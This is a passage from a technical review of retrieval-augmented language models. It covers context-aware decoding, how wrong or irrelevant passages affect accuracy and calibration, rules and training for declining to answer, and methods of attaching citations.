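Shi and colleagues tested a = 1 on questions with swapped answers, like those of Longpre and colleagues. The share of LLaMA-30B's answers that matched the altered passage rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. With the original passages, its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. LLaMA-30B is an early Meta model that was not trained to follow instructions. FLAN-T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model that was, gained much less with the altered passages, rising from 73.0% to 77.1%, and fell from 85.5% to 82.5% with the original ones. Current assistants already follow most passages, so they probably have less to gain than LLaMA did.

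The method can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 from memory, and a loosely related passage lowers it to 0.7 while raising a wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.3. The right answer is still more likely under ordinary decoding. With a = 1, however, the right answer scores 0.7² / 0.9 ≈ 0.54 and the wrong one scores 0.3² / 0.1 = 0.9, which gives the wrong answer a probability of about 62%. The formula amplifies the change a passage causes, whether or not the passage is relevant. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) proposes a version intended to avoid making answers worse, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) presents another variant.

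The second run adds little computation when the passages are long, because it leaves them out. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) gives a formula for the extra computation, which comes to about 5% for 2,500 tokens of passages, a 20-token question and a 100-token answer. A bigger obstacle is that the method needs the model's probabilities for every possible token, which many commercial services don't provide.

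### When the passage is wrong

All these methods make the model follow its passages more closely, so they also make it repeat more of the passages' errors. In 2024 Google's search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza, presumably because the system had retrieved erroneous or satirical pages. Sun and colleagues gave a model an absurd passage about toothache and asked whether people can treat a toothache at home. The model faithfully repeated the passage's advice to polish the tooth with sandpaper and apply a few drops of motor oil.

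How much such errors matter depends on how often passages are wrong and how much the model already knows. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the *ClashEval* questions correctly from memory and 94.1% with a correct passage. When it knew the answer and the passage was wrong, it kept its own answer 32.7% of the time. If a share w of passages is wrong, and the errors fall equally on facts it knows and facts it doesn't, its accuracy with passages is roughly

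(1 − w) × 0.941 + w × 0.467 × 0.327

Accuracy with passages stays above 46.7% until about 60% of the passages are wrong. But if the model knew 90% of the answers and otherwise behaved the same way, passages would lower its accuracy once more than about 6% of them were wrong. Deferring to passages therefore makes sense for obscure or recent facts, but is riskier for established facts, especially if the passages come from the open web, where someone may have planted false text.

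Wu and colleagues tested a way to choose case by case between the passage and the model's memory. The model answers once with the passage and once without, and the system keeps the answer with the higher average token probability. Even an incorrect passage tends to raise this probability, so a second version compares percentiles, which rank each answer's probability against those of other answers produced in the same way.

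They tested GPT-4o on cases where only its memory or only the passage was right, giving both groups equal weight. The percentile method raised its accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. The share of cases in which it wrongly followed the passage fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while the share in which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The method is worthwhile if wrong passages are common, but they made up half the cases in this test, far more than in most collections. With fewer wrong passages, the extra rejections of right ones could outweigh the gain.

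Retrieving more documents can help too. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each altered one, GPT-4o followed the wrong answer 38% of the time instead of 58%. But the extra text lowered accuracy when the passage was correct. Claude Opus answered 93.9% of questions correctly with the correct passage alone, and 84.3% with four other documents added. A system can also report that its sources disagree instead of choosing between them.

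### Accuracy with and without search

Despite these risks, retrieval has made answers much more accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 94.1% when it was given correct passages, as it would be if the search never failed. The gain was largest for recent news, where accuracy rose from 8.8% to 97.1%.

In ordinary use, the model has to find the passages itself. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested models on 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The models had to identify which of four confidence labels the scientists had given each statement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 48.7% of the time without search and 89.3% with it. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 45.0% to 88.3%. Letting Flash reason for longer without search raised its accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage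 points and sometimes lowered it.

The reports print these labels next to the statements, so a search could find the missing label. The result shows that search is very good for looking up a published judgement, but it is weaker evidence that search helps a model assess scientific confidence for itself.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests from Google that includes 2,104 questions to answer from memory and 1,884 to answer with web search. All models used the same search engine. In the table, wrong answers are all those that were neither right nor declined, including a few that the grader couldn't classify.

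| Model | Memory: right | Memory: wrong | Memory: declined | Search: right | Search: wrong | Search: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 33.6% | 7.9% | 75.3% | 19.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 55.5% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% |

All four models gave far fewer wrong answers with search, but the two tests use different questions, so the differences don't measure the effect of search alone. The memory test kept only questions that five open models had failed. The search test left out every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without searching. With search, Flash answered 60.0% of the remaining questions correctly. Its score on them without search was zero because of how they were chosen, so the comparison overstates the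 gain somewhat. Flash might have answered a few of them correctly on a second try without search.

Scores have since risen a little. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both tests in March 2026, scoring 78.9% from memory and 85.6% with search.

Models have also become better at answering from memory. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) tests memory alone with 1,000 short factual questions. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5% of them correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 72.1%. Search therefore has less room to improve answers to such questions.

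How many guesses search can prevent also depends on how often a model declines to answer when it has only its memory. Epoch AI found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models not to decline. Its newer scores therefore include guesses that some models would not otherwise have made, and comparing them with scores from a search test could exaggerate how much guessing search prevents.

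More recently, Braintrust, a company that makes software for testing AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 with and without You.com's search service (*You.com vs built-in web search*, 2026). Search raised their accuracy by 34.2 to 76.4 percentage points. Gains in everyday use are probably smaller, because a test of a search service tends to favour questions that need searching. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 47.9 points without search to 5.6 points with it, so what each model had memorised made little difference to its score with search.

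## Deciding when to answer, hedge or decline

If a user asks about parental leave and adoption, and the search finds only the rules on parental leave, the assistant should answer that part and say that it found nothing on adoption. To do this reliably, the system needs to judge whether the retrieved passages contain the answer and estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

### Whether the passages contain an answer

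*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question's context as sufficient when its passages provide a plausible answer, even if that answer is false. An outdated handbook that gives 16 weeks is sufficient for the question about weeks. Because the test doesn't check whether the answer is true, it can be used in a live system, which has no answer key.

The passages have to supply every step needed to reach the answer. A passage that gives New York as the birthplace of Bob's mother isn't enough to establish where Bob was born, unless the text also states that his mother is called Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille would resolve the ambiguity.

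Joren and colleagues labelled 115 sets of questions and passages by hand, choosing hard cases in which the text often named the right person or place without answering the question. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of the labels with one worked example in its instructions and 87% without it. Searching the text for the known right answer matched 81%, but a live system couldn't use this method because it wouldn't have the answer.

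Another method takes less computation. It uses the numbers inside the model to judge whether the passage can answer the question, before the model writes anything. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to do this for two open models. Their unanswerable training examples included a question about the Western Bloc paired with a passage about the Eastern Bloc. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier's accuracy, averaged over answerable and unanswerable questions, was 88.8%. It fell to 86.4% when the unanswerable training examples had no passage. The more accurate classifier let through more right answers, but also more answers to questions that the passage couldn't answer.

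### What models do when the passages fall short

Joren and colleagues found that models declined to answer less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. GPT-4o went from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. The figures appear to come from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, so declining without a source was often sensible.

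Retrieval is partly meant to produce a fall of this kind. The passages were sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions, so a model that declined only the rest would have declined 22.6%. Gemini's rate was a little below that and Claude's was more than twice as high, but neither rate measures whether the model declined the right questions. The 115 hand-labelled items are more informative on that.

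| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

All three models declined to answer far more often when the passages were insufficient, but Gemini and Claude still gave wrong answers to more than a third of those questions. There were only 52 such questions, so Gemini's 40.4% is 21 wrong answers.

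Declining every time the passages are insufficient would be a mistake. On larger sets of questions, the leading models of the time answered 35% to 62% of such cases correctly. Often they already knew the answer, and sometimes a yes-or-no question gave them an even chance of guessing it. In other cases they combined information from the passage with what they remembered. One question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played on a television series. The passage listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, which a model could supply if it remembered the series.

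Some questions have no answer for a search to find. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions were about the future or unsolved problems ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), contained a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or left out essential information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). A reply that only asked which Georgia the user meant counted as declining.

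Xie and colleagues report that, across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the rate at which models correctly declined unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of this drop comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and two of the largest, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, hardly changed. The model that graded the replies agreed with human graders 84% of the time, so differences of a point or two mean little.

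The results for questions with missing information are more worrying, because models handled these questions badly with or without search. They declined or asked for clarification 27.7% of the time without search and 22.0% with it. The best reply to the question about Georgia is probably a hedge that gives Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the state.

OpenAI's o4-mini gained no more accuracy after about seven searches, but further searching kept making it worse at declining when it should. Models declined more often when the results included a passage saying that the answer was unknown or the premise false. Such passages are probably scarce, because few people write pages to deny obviously false claims, such as that tigers lay eggs.

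### Measuring calibration

A system can decline whenever its confidence is below some cut-off, but this works well only if the confidence is calibrated. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, commonly ten, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

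Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It holds 60 of them at 90% confidence, and 45 of those are right, which is 75%. It holds the other 40 at 60% confidence, and 24 of those are right, which is exactly 60%. The error is

0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the same 100 answers it is

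(45 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9² + 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.222

Lower is better on both measures, and a model that always reports 50% has a Brier score of 0.25.

Two sets of confidence figures can have the same calibration error but different Brier scores. The model in the example got 69 answers right in all. If it reported 69% every time, its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score would be 0.214, but the figure wouldn't help tell good answers from bad ones. If it instead lowered its 90% answers to 75% and left the others at 60%, its calibration error would again be zero, but its Brier score would improve to 0.209 because it would be separating safer answers from riskier ones.

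### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer. This works with any commercial service. But the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it may not match the model's accuracy unless the model has been trained to make it match.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly and see how often the answers agree. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, generated 16 answers to each question, with some randomness in the choice of words. Their basic measure of confidence is the share of answers that match the most common one. If 12 of the 16 answers are "20 weeks", the confidence is 12/16, or 75%. A stricter version subtracts the runner-up's share, so if three other answers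 are "16 weeks", the confidence is 12/16 − 3/16, or 56%. Sampling takes many times as much computation as generating a single answer, and a model that copies the same mistake from a passage all 16 times still gets a confidence of 100%.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence by the average token probability, which Wu and colleagues also used to choose between a retrieved passage and the model's memory. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.55 has a confidence of 0.8. This method doesn't require generating extra answers, but many services don't reveal the probabilities. The average also depends partly on wording, because the probability may be split among several natural phrasings of a true answer. A variant is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability of the word "True" as the confidence.

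### Why retrieval can improve or ruin calibration

Zhou and colleagues controlled how many of the passages contained the answer and filled the rest with irrelevant passages chosen because they resembled the question. They tested a small Llama model in English and a small Qwen model in Chinese. The table gives Brier scores for confidence measured by agreement between samples, excluding questions that the model declined.

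| Passages supplied | Llama, English | Qwen, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| 10 irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| 1 supporting, 9 irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| 1 supporting, 19 irrelevant | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| 5 supporting, 5 irrelevant | 0.010 | 0.150 |

One supporting passage among ten was enough to improve the scores sharply, and doubling the total by adding irrelevant passages made almost no difference. When all the passages were irrelevant, the models became overconfident in their answers.

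The models also declined questions that they could have answered. Without passages, Qwen2.5-7B declined 2.7% of all questions and none of those it could answer correctly. With ten irrelevant passages, it declined 36.3% of all questions and 35.5% of those it could answer correctly. Although it declined more often, the share of its remaining answers that were right fell from 41% to 17%. When one of the ten passages supported the correct answer, it declined no questions and got 86% right.

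Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, report much worse results for retrieval. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, gave them three retrieved passages each time, and asked for their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The average calibration error ranged from 0.409 to 0.583, depending on the model and the search method. They cite 0.25 as the point beyond which earlier researchers considered calibration unsatisfactory. The percentages were also poor at picking out errors. A randomly chosen right answer should nearly always have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, but for these models it did so only 55% to 68% of the time, where 50% is chance.

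They then started with a passage that supported the right answer and added two others. When the added passages contradicted it, calibration became much worse, but the models' average stated confidence barely changed. When the added passages were merely unhelpful, average confidence rose, apparently because the models treated more text as more evidence. *When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar overconfidence in systems that retrieve linked facts from a database instead of passages.

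Zhou and Liu disagree mostly because their models were given different passages. A model whose stated confidence is always 90% looks perfectly calibrated if its passages make it right 90% of the time, but has a calibration error of 0.5 if they make it right 40% of the time. Zhou and colleagues' good results come from questions where one passage had the answer and none supported a different answer. Liu and colleagues' worst results come from real searches, which often missed the answer, and from contradictory passages.

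The method of measuring confidence matters too. When Zhou and colleagues asked the English-language model to state its confidence as a percentage, its Brier score was 0.445 without passages, 0.208 with one supporting passage among ten, and 0.139 with ten irrelevant ones. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern for repeated sampling, so passage quality alone can't explain the results.

A good average can also hide the cases that matter most. In the earlier example of a search that fails on 15% of questions, overall accuracy was 83.75%. If the model always reports 95% confidence, its calibration error is only about 0.11. But when the search fails, the model is right only 20% of the time, a gap of 75 points. The reader can't tell from the reported confidence which searches failed.

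### Setting a rule for declining

Neither the passages nor the model's confidence is a reliable guide alone, so Joren and colleagues used both to estimate the risk that an answer would be wrong. They did this with logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The system declines to answer when the estimated risk is above a limit the developer chooses. A medical service might set the limit low and decline often, while a brainstorming tool could set it high.

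HotpotQA questions often need several documents. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of them, using the sufficiency judgement with confidence made its answers more than 5% more accurate than using confidence alone. Google's smaller Gemma 27B gained more than 10% on the same questions when it answered only those with the highest scores. The sufficiency judgement did not improve accuracy on Musique, a harder set on which Gemma got only 18.4% right overall.

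Zhou and colleagues more directly address the problem of models declining questions they can answer. Their system first measures the model's confidence without passages, then how much the passages change it. It considers declining only when these measurements suggest that the answer is in neither the model's memory nor the passages. In the worst case, where all ten passages were irrelevant, the system wrongly declined 28.2% of the questions the model knew, compared with 77.0% for a plain confidence cut-off. It answered correctly or rightly declined 52.3% of all questions, compared with 43.7% for the cut-off. The extra step requires more sampling, and it again risks outdated answers from memory when facts have changed.

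### Training models to decline

Training a model on examples whose answer is "I don't know" can leave it declining less often than before. Joren and colleagues changed the answer to "I don't know" in a fifth of the examples they used to train Mistral 7B, all with passages insufficient to answer the question. Before this training, the model answered 28.8% of Musique questions correctly and declined 11.8%. Afterwards it answered 23.0% correctly and declined only 2.2%, so it made more errors. Training on the correct answers alone had eliminated declining, and the changed examples restored only a little of it.

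Other versions make the model decline too often. R-tuning replaces the answers to questions that a model gets wrong with an admission of ignorance. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to Qwen and supplied ten irrelevant passages, the model declined 67.8% of the questions it could answer on its own, up from 35.5%. Putting irrelevant passages into the training examples brought this down to 27.0%. But that model had learned to rely less on passages in general, and it declined 23% of questions even when one of the ten passages had the answer, which the original model had never done.

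Liu and colleagues trained models to judge whether each passage can answer the question and whether the passages together point to one answer, then to answer and give a percentage confidence. From many generated responses, they kept about 2,000 in which the judgements were correct and the confidence best matched whether the answer was right. Averaged over the four models, calibration error fell from 0.405 to 0.296. Training on the same answers and percentages without the judgements left it at 0.406, which is good evidence that the judgements caused the improvement. Instructing the models to follow these steps, without training them, reduced it to 0.350.

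An error of 0.296 is still above the 0.25 line, and the training mainly corrected the percentages, not the answers. Its rule that the model should fall back on memory when passages contradict each other is also questionable, because that memory may be out of date. The model may at least answer with less confidence, which was the purpose of the rule.

CalibraRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. With c as the average token probability, the rewards are

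- for a right answer: 1 − 0.5 × (1 − c)²
- for a wrong answer: −1 − 0.5 × c²

The reward for a wrong answer is −1.405 at 0.9 confidence and −1.045 at 0.3. The reward for declining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. The software uses the numbers of right and wrong attempts to calculate the probability q that the model's accuracy on that question is below 50%, then sets the reward for declining at 0.5 × (2q − 1). If one attempt was right and five were wrong, q is about 0.94 and the reward is 0.44. If five were right and one was wrong, the reward is −0.44.

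Zhang and colleagues' published scores are enough to calculate how often each version of Meta's LLaMA3-8B answered correctly, answered incorrectly or gave no answer. All versions received the same five passages for each question.

| Training | Natural Questions: right | Wrong | Declined | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, told to decline if unsure | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% | 51.1% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
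| Reward for right answers only | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% | 73.5% | 26.5% | 0.0% |
| Right 1, declined 0, wrong −1 | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% | 68.3% | 18.9% | 12.8% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% | 60.9% | 15.0% | 24.1% |

The scheme in the second row rewards guessing most directly. Compared with it, Zhang and colleagues' method, CalibraRL, removed about three quarters of the errors on Natural Questions but also nearly half of the right answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, CalibraRL scores 26.5 − 12.1 = 14.4 on Natural Questions, practically the same as the 14.3 for the simpler scheme in the third row. On TriviaQA the simpler scheme scores higher, by 49.4 to 45.9. CalibraRL is the better choice when errors do more harm than that, as they might in a hospital.

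The confidence figures also improved. On Natural Questions, calibration error among the answers LLaMA3-8B did give fell from 0.318 to 0.193. Across both models and all three sets of questions, it fell by an average of 30.8%.

### Evidence from larger models

The calibration experiments by Zhou, Liu and Zhang all used open models with around 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading assistants. For those assistants, the best-known test of knowing when to decline measures memory alone. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, ask 6,000 specialist questions on 42 topics, without documents or search, and tell the model that declining is better than a wrong answer. They report two figures:

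- Omniscience Index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong / all questions without a fully right answer

When the index launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort answered 39% of the questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all questions, which puts its index near −10.

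Progress since then has been fast. In 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* put GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. Artificial Analysis reports that, on a revised version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and two Gemini 4 models have a hallucination rate of 4%. A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model can answer many questions correctly. The lowest rate on the earlier list, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

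Still, the improvement suggests that poor judgement about when to decline isn't inherent to language models. It is less clear how far the improvement carries over to answers with retrieved passages, where the model has to assess the text as well as its own memory.

The same calculation, applied to the FACTS tests by Cheng and colleagues, shows how often a model answered wrongly instead of declining when it didn't give the right answer. The rate was 94% from memory and 73% with search for Gemini 3 Pro, 70% and 59% for GPT-5, 81% and 78% for Grok 4, and 80% and 37% for Claude 4.5 Opus. With search, all four declined a larger share of the questions they couldn't get right, the opposite of what Joren and colleagues' older results would suggest. However, the memory and search tests use different questions, so search may not be the cause. Neither FACTS nor AA-Omniscience supplies deliberately unhelpful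 passages, so they can't show whether the best current models still become more confident when they retrieve pages that don't contain the answer.

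## Attaching citations to an answer

An assistant that answers a question also has to tell the reader where the answer came from. Suppose it writes that employees get 20 weeks of parental leave. It could name a handbook from memory, cite a retrieved passage by number as it writes, search for a matching passage afterwards, or point to an exact sentence in a document it received. These citations can look the same, but they provide different guarantees.

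| How the citation comes about | What it guarantees | Extra cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference written from memory | Nothing, not even that the source exists | None | An invented paper, or a real one with the wrong authors |
| Marker written along with the answer | The source was among those supplied, if software rejects unknown numbers | A few tokens, sometimes a worse answer | A passage on the same subject that doesn't state the claim |
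| Source found after the answer | The source exists | Another search and a longer wait | A passage that resembles the claim, or an outdated one that agrees with it |
| Pointer to an exact span | The quoted words are in the document | Numbering the text | A real quotation that doesn't support the claim or omits a condition |

### References written from memory

A model without search writes a reference as it writes any other text, by predicting likely words. It can therefore produce a plausible title, the names of people who work on the subject and a correctly formatted identifier even when they don't all belong to the same paper.

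Early chatbots often invented references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024) asked for studies of shoulder injuries and found that GPT-3.5 invented 39.6% of its references, GPT-4 28.6% and Google's Bard 91.4%. They counted a reference as invented if two of its title, first author and year were wrong, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those from the 2023 study.

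The problem is smaller now but far from solved. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models without web search to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that the researchers couldn't find in any of four large indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were right in every detail. The test may be harder than ordinary use, because 50 of the 69 removed references were themselves invented, and those passages may have no obvious real paper to cite.

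Even when the model cited a real paper, it often listed the wrong authors. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. Usually the model named the first author correctly and made up the others. A reader who checks only that the title exists would miss these errors.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, largely because it declined 52.1% of the requests. It invented 21.3% of the references it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13.0%.

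Naser found that all ten models in his test invented more references when he asked for recent works than when he asked for classics, which is consistent with parametric memory being weak on rarely mentioned facts. When he asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 responses included any. Of the works that at least three models named, 95.6% were real, so agreement between models was a useful filter. However, it favours famous works, which are the easiest to find without a model.

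Published papers also contain invented references. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers in which the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference, in computer science. Another conference, ICLR, ran an automatic reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, but reported that the checker also flagged a significant number of genuine references.

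### Invented details after a search

Search should prevent most of these errors, but only if the details of the source reach the reader unchanged. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model connected to a database can still corrupt a record while copying it. This may be one reason *GhostCite* (2026) found no consistent benefit from online search when it tested 13 models, whose invalid-citation rates ranged from 14% to 95%. Topaz and colleagues suggest that the search system supply the full record so that the model doesn't have to complete it.

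Models can also invent web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems, most of them with web search. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of links didn't open. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of the web, so those pages had probably never existed. The researchers regard these rates as lower bounds, but their method would also count a real page as invented if the archive had never saved it.

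The split between dead and invented links suggests how a system works. OpenAI's deep research agent searches in many steps and writes a long report. Of its links, 10.1% failed, and about two thirds of those led to pages that had once existed, which it had probably found in an out-of-date index. For four other OpenAI models, none of the failed links had an archived copy, as one would expect if the models had made up the addresses.

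Broken links are easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of links known to be broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5-nano did worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because sites blocked automatic visits, and it didn't check whether the pages supported the claims.

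### Markers written along with the answer

To add citations, the software numbers the retrieved passages and tells the model to put the number of its source after each claim. The model generates this number the same way it generates any other token. Software can delete numbers that match no passage, so every remaining citation leads to a supplied source, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it is the right one.

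Citation markers add very little text, but asking for them can make the answer worse. In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested models on documents that often ran to thousands of words. Asking for citations lowered GPT-4o's average correctness score from 78.2 to 69.4 out of 100, but Claude 3 Sonnet's only from 78.3 to 77.6. The researchers attribute the drops to the unfamiliar format, so newer models with more training in citing may lose less.

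*VeriCite* (2025) describes a way to check the first draft. The model writes an answer with citation markers, then receives each passage separately, judges whether it helps to answer the question, and, if so, extracts the supporting evidence. This catches some mistakes but requires an extra model call for each passage.

Which sources a model cites also depends partly on how they are labelled. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, gave Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 sets of passages in which only one contained the answer, and labelled each passage as written by a human or by a language model. In one version, a language model had rewritten the passage containing the answer. Llama 3 cited that passage for 69.6% of questions when it was labelled correctly and for 77.6% when it was falsely labelled as human-written. GPT-4's rate rose from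 64.6% to 72.2%.

The same attribution bias appeared with all three models and both sets of questions, and the human label raised the citation rate by 7 to 18 percentage points. The answer passage always carried the opposite label from the rest, so it stood out equally in both conditions. The answers hardly changed. Llama 3's accuracy, for instance, was 73.0% with the true labels and 74.8% with the false ones. The label therefore affected which passage the models cited more than what they answered, which suggests that choosing a citation and choosing an answer are partly separate processes.

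### Sources found after the answer

A system can instead write the whole answer first, divide it into claims, search for each claim and attach the best match as a citation. This works with any text, including an answer the model wrote from memory or an essay by a person. It needs at least one more search, and the reader has to wait for it.

Searching for passages that agree with an answer can make a wrong answer look well supported. If the model gives the old figure of 16 weeks from memory, a search for "16 weeks of parental leave" will tend to find the old handbook, while a search for the question itself might have found the current one. A passage that is only similar to the answer can also rank first, and the system may attach it unless a further step checks the wording.

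### Pointers to exact spans

A marker that refers to a whole passage leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence, whereas a pointer gives its position. In Anthropic's Citations feature, the developer supplies the documents, and the response includes the cited text and its location in them. Software copies the words from the document, so the model can't misquote them, but it can still choose the wrong words to cite. For example, "Employees get 20 weeks" may be an exact quotation but leave out a condition in the next sentence that limits the leave to people with a year's service.

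LongCite trains open models to write such pointers. Its software numbers every sentence in a document, and the model follows each statement with a range such as 302–303. Zhang and colleagues produced the 44,600 training examples automatically:

1. A language model invents a question about a long document and answers it.
2. The software uses sentences from the answer to search the document for passages of 128 tokens, and the model adds citations to those passages.
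3. The model picks out the supporting sentences within each cited passage.
4. The software discards examples with too few citations.

The citation scores ran from 0 to 100 and measured whether the cited text supported each statement and whether each citation was relevant, with GPT-4o as the judge. Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.7, and LongCite-8B, the version trained to cite its sources, scored 72.0. GPT-4o scored 65.6, and its citations averaged 220 tokens, compared with 85 for LongCite-8B, so readers had much more text to look through. The training also improved the answers. LongCite-8B scored 71.7 for correctness, while a version trained on the same questions without citations scored 67.6.

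In steps 2 and 3, the system matched sources to a finished answer. LongCite therefore learned from citations added after the answer was written, even though it produces its own citations while writing the answer. Its scores are good evidence that the cited sentences support the answers, but they don't establish that the model relied on those sentences.

### Removing text to see what the model used

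Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, find the source by experiment. They call the usual kind of citation corroborative, because it identifies text that supports a statement, and their own kind contributive, because it identifies text that caused the model to write it. The method works with an existing model and needs no training of that model. It removes a random selection of sentences from the documents, about half on average, and calculates the probability p that the model would still write the same statement. After repeating this with different selections, it fits the formula

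ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Each v is 1 if the software kept that sentence and 0 if it removed it, and each w is the sentence's score. The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. If a statement has a probability of 0.8 with a sentence and 0.2 without it, removing the sentence lowers the log-odds from 1.39 to −1.39, so the sentence gets a score of about 2.77.

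For a document of 98 sentences, ordinary regression would need at least 99 trials to estimate the 98 scores and the constant b. ContextCite uses a version of regression called LASSO, which sets most scores to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 trials were enough for 98 sentences.

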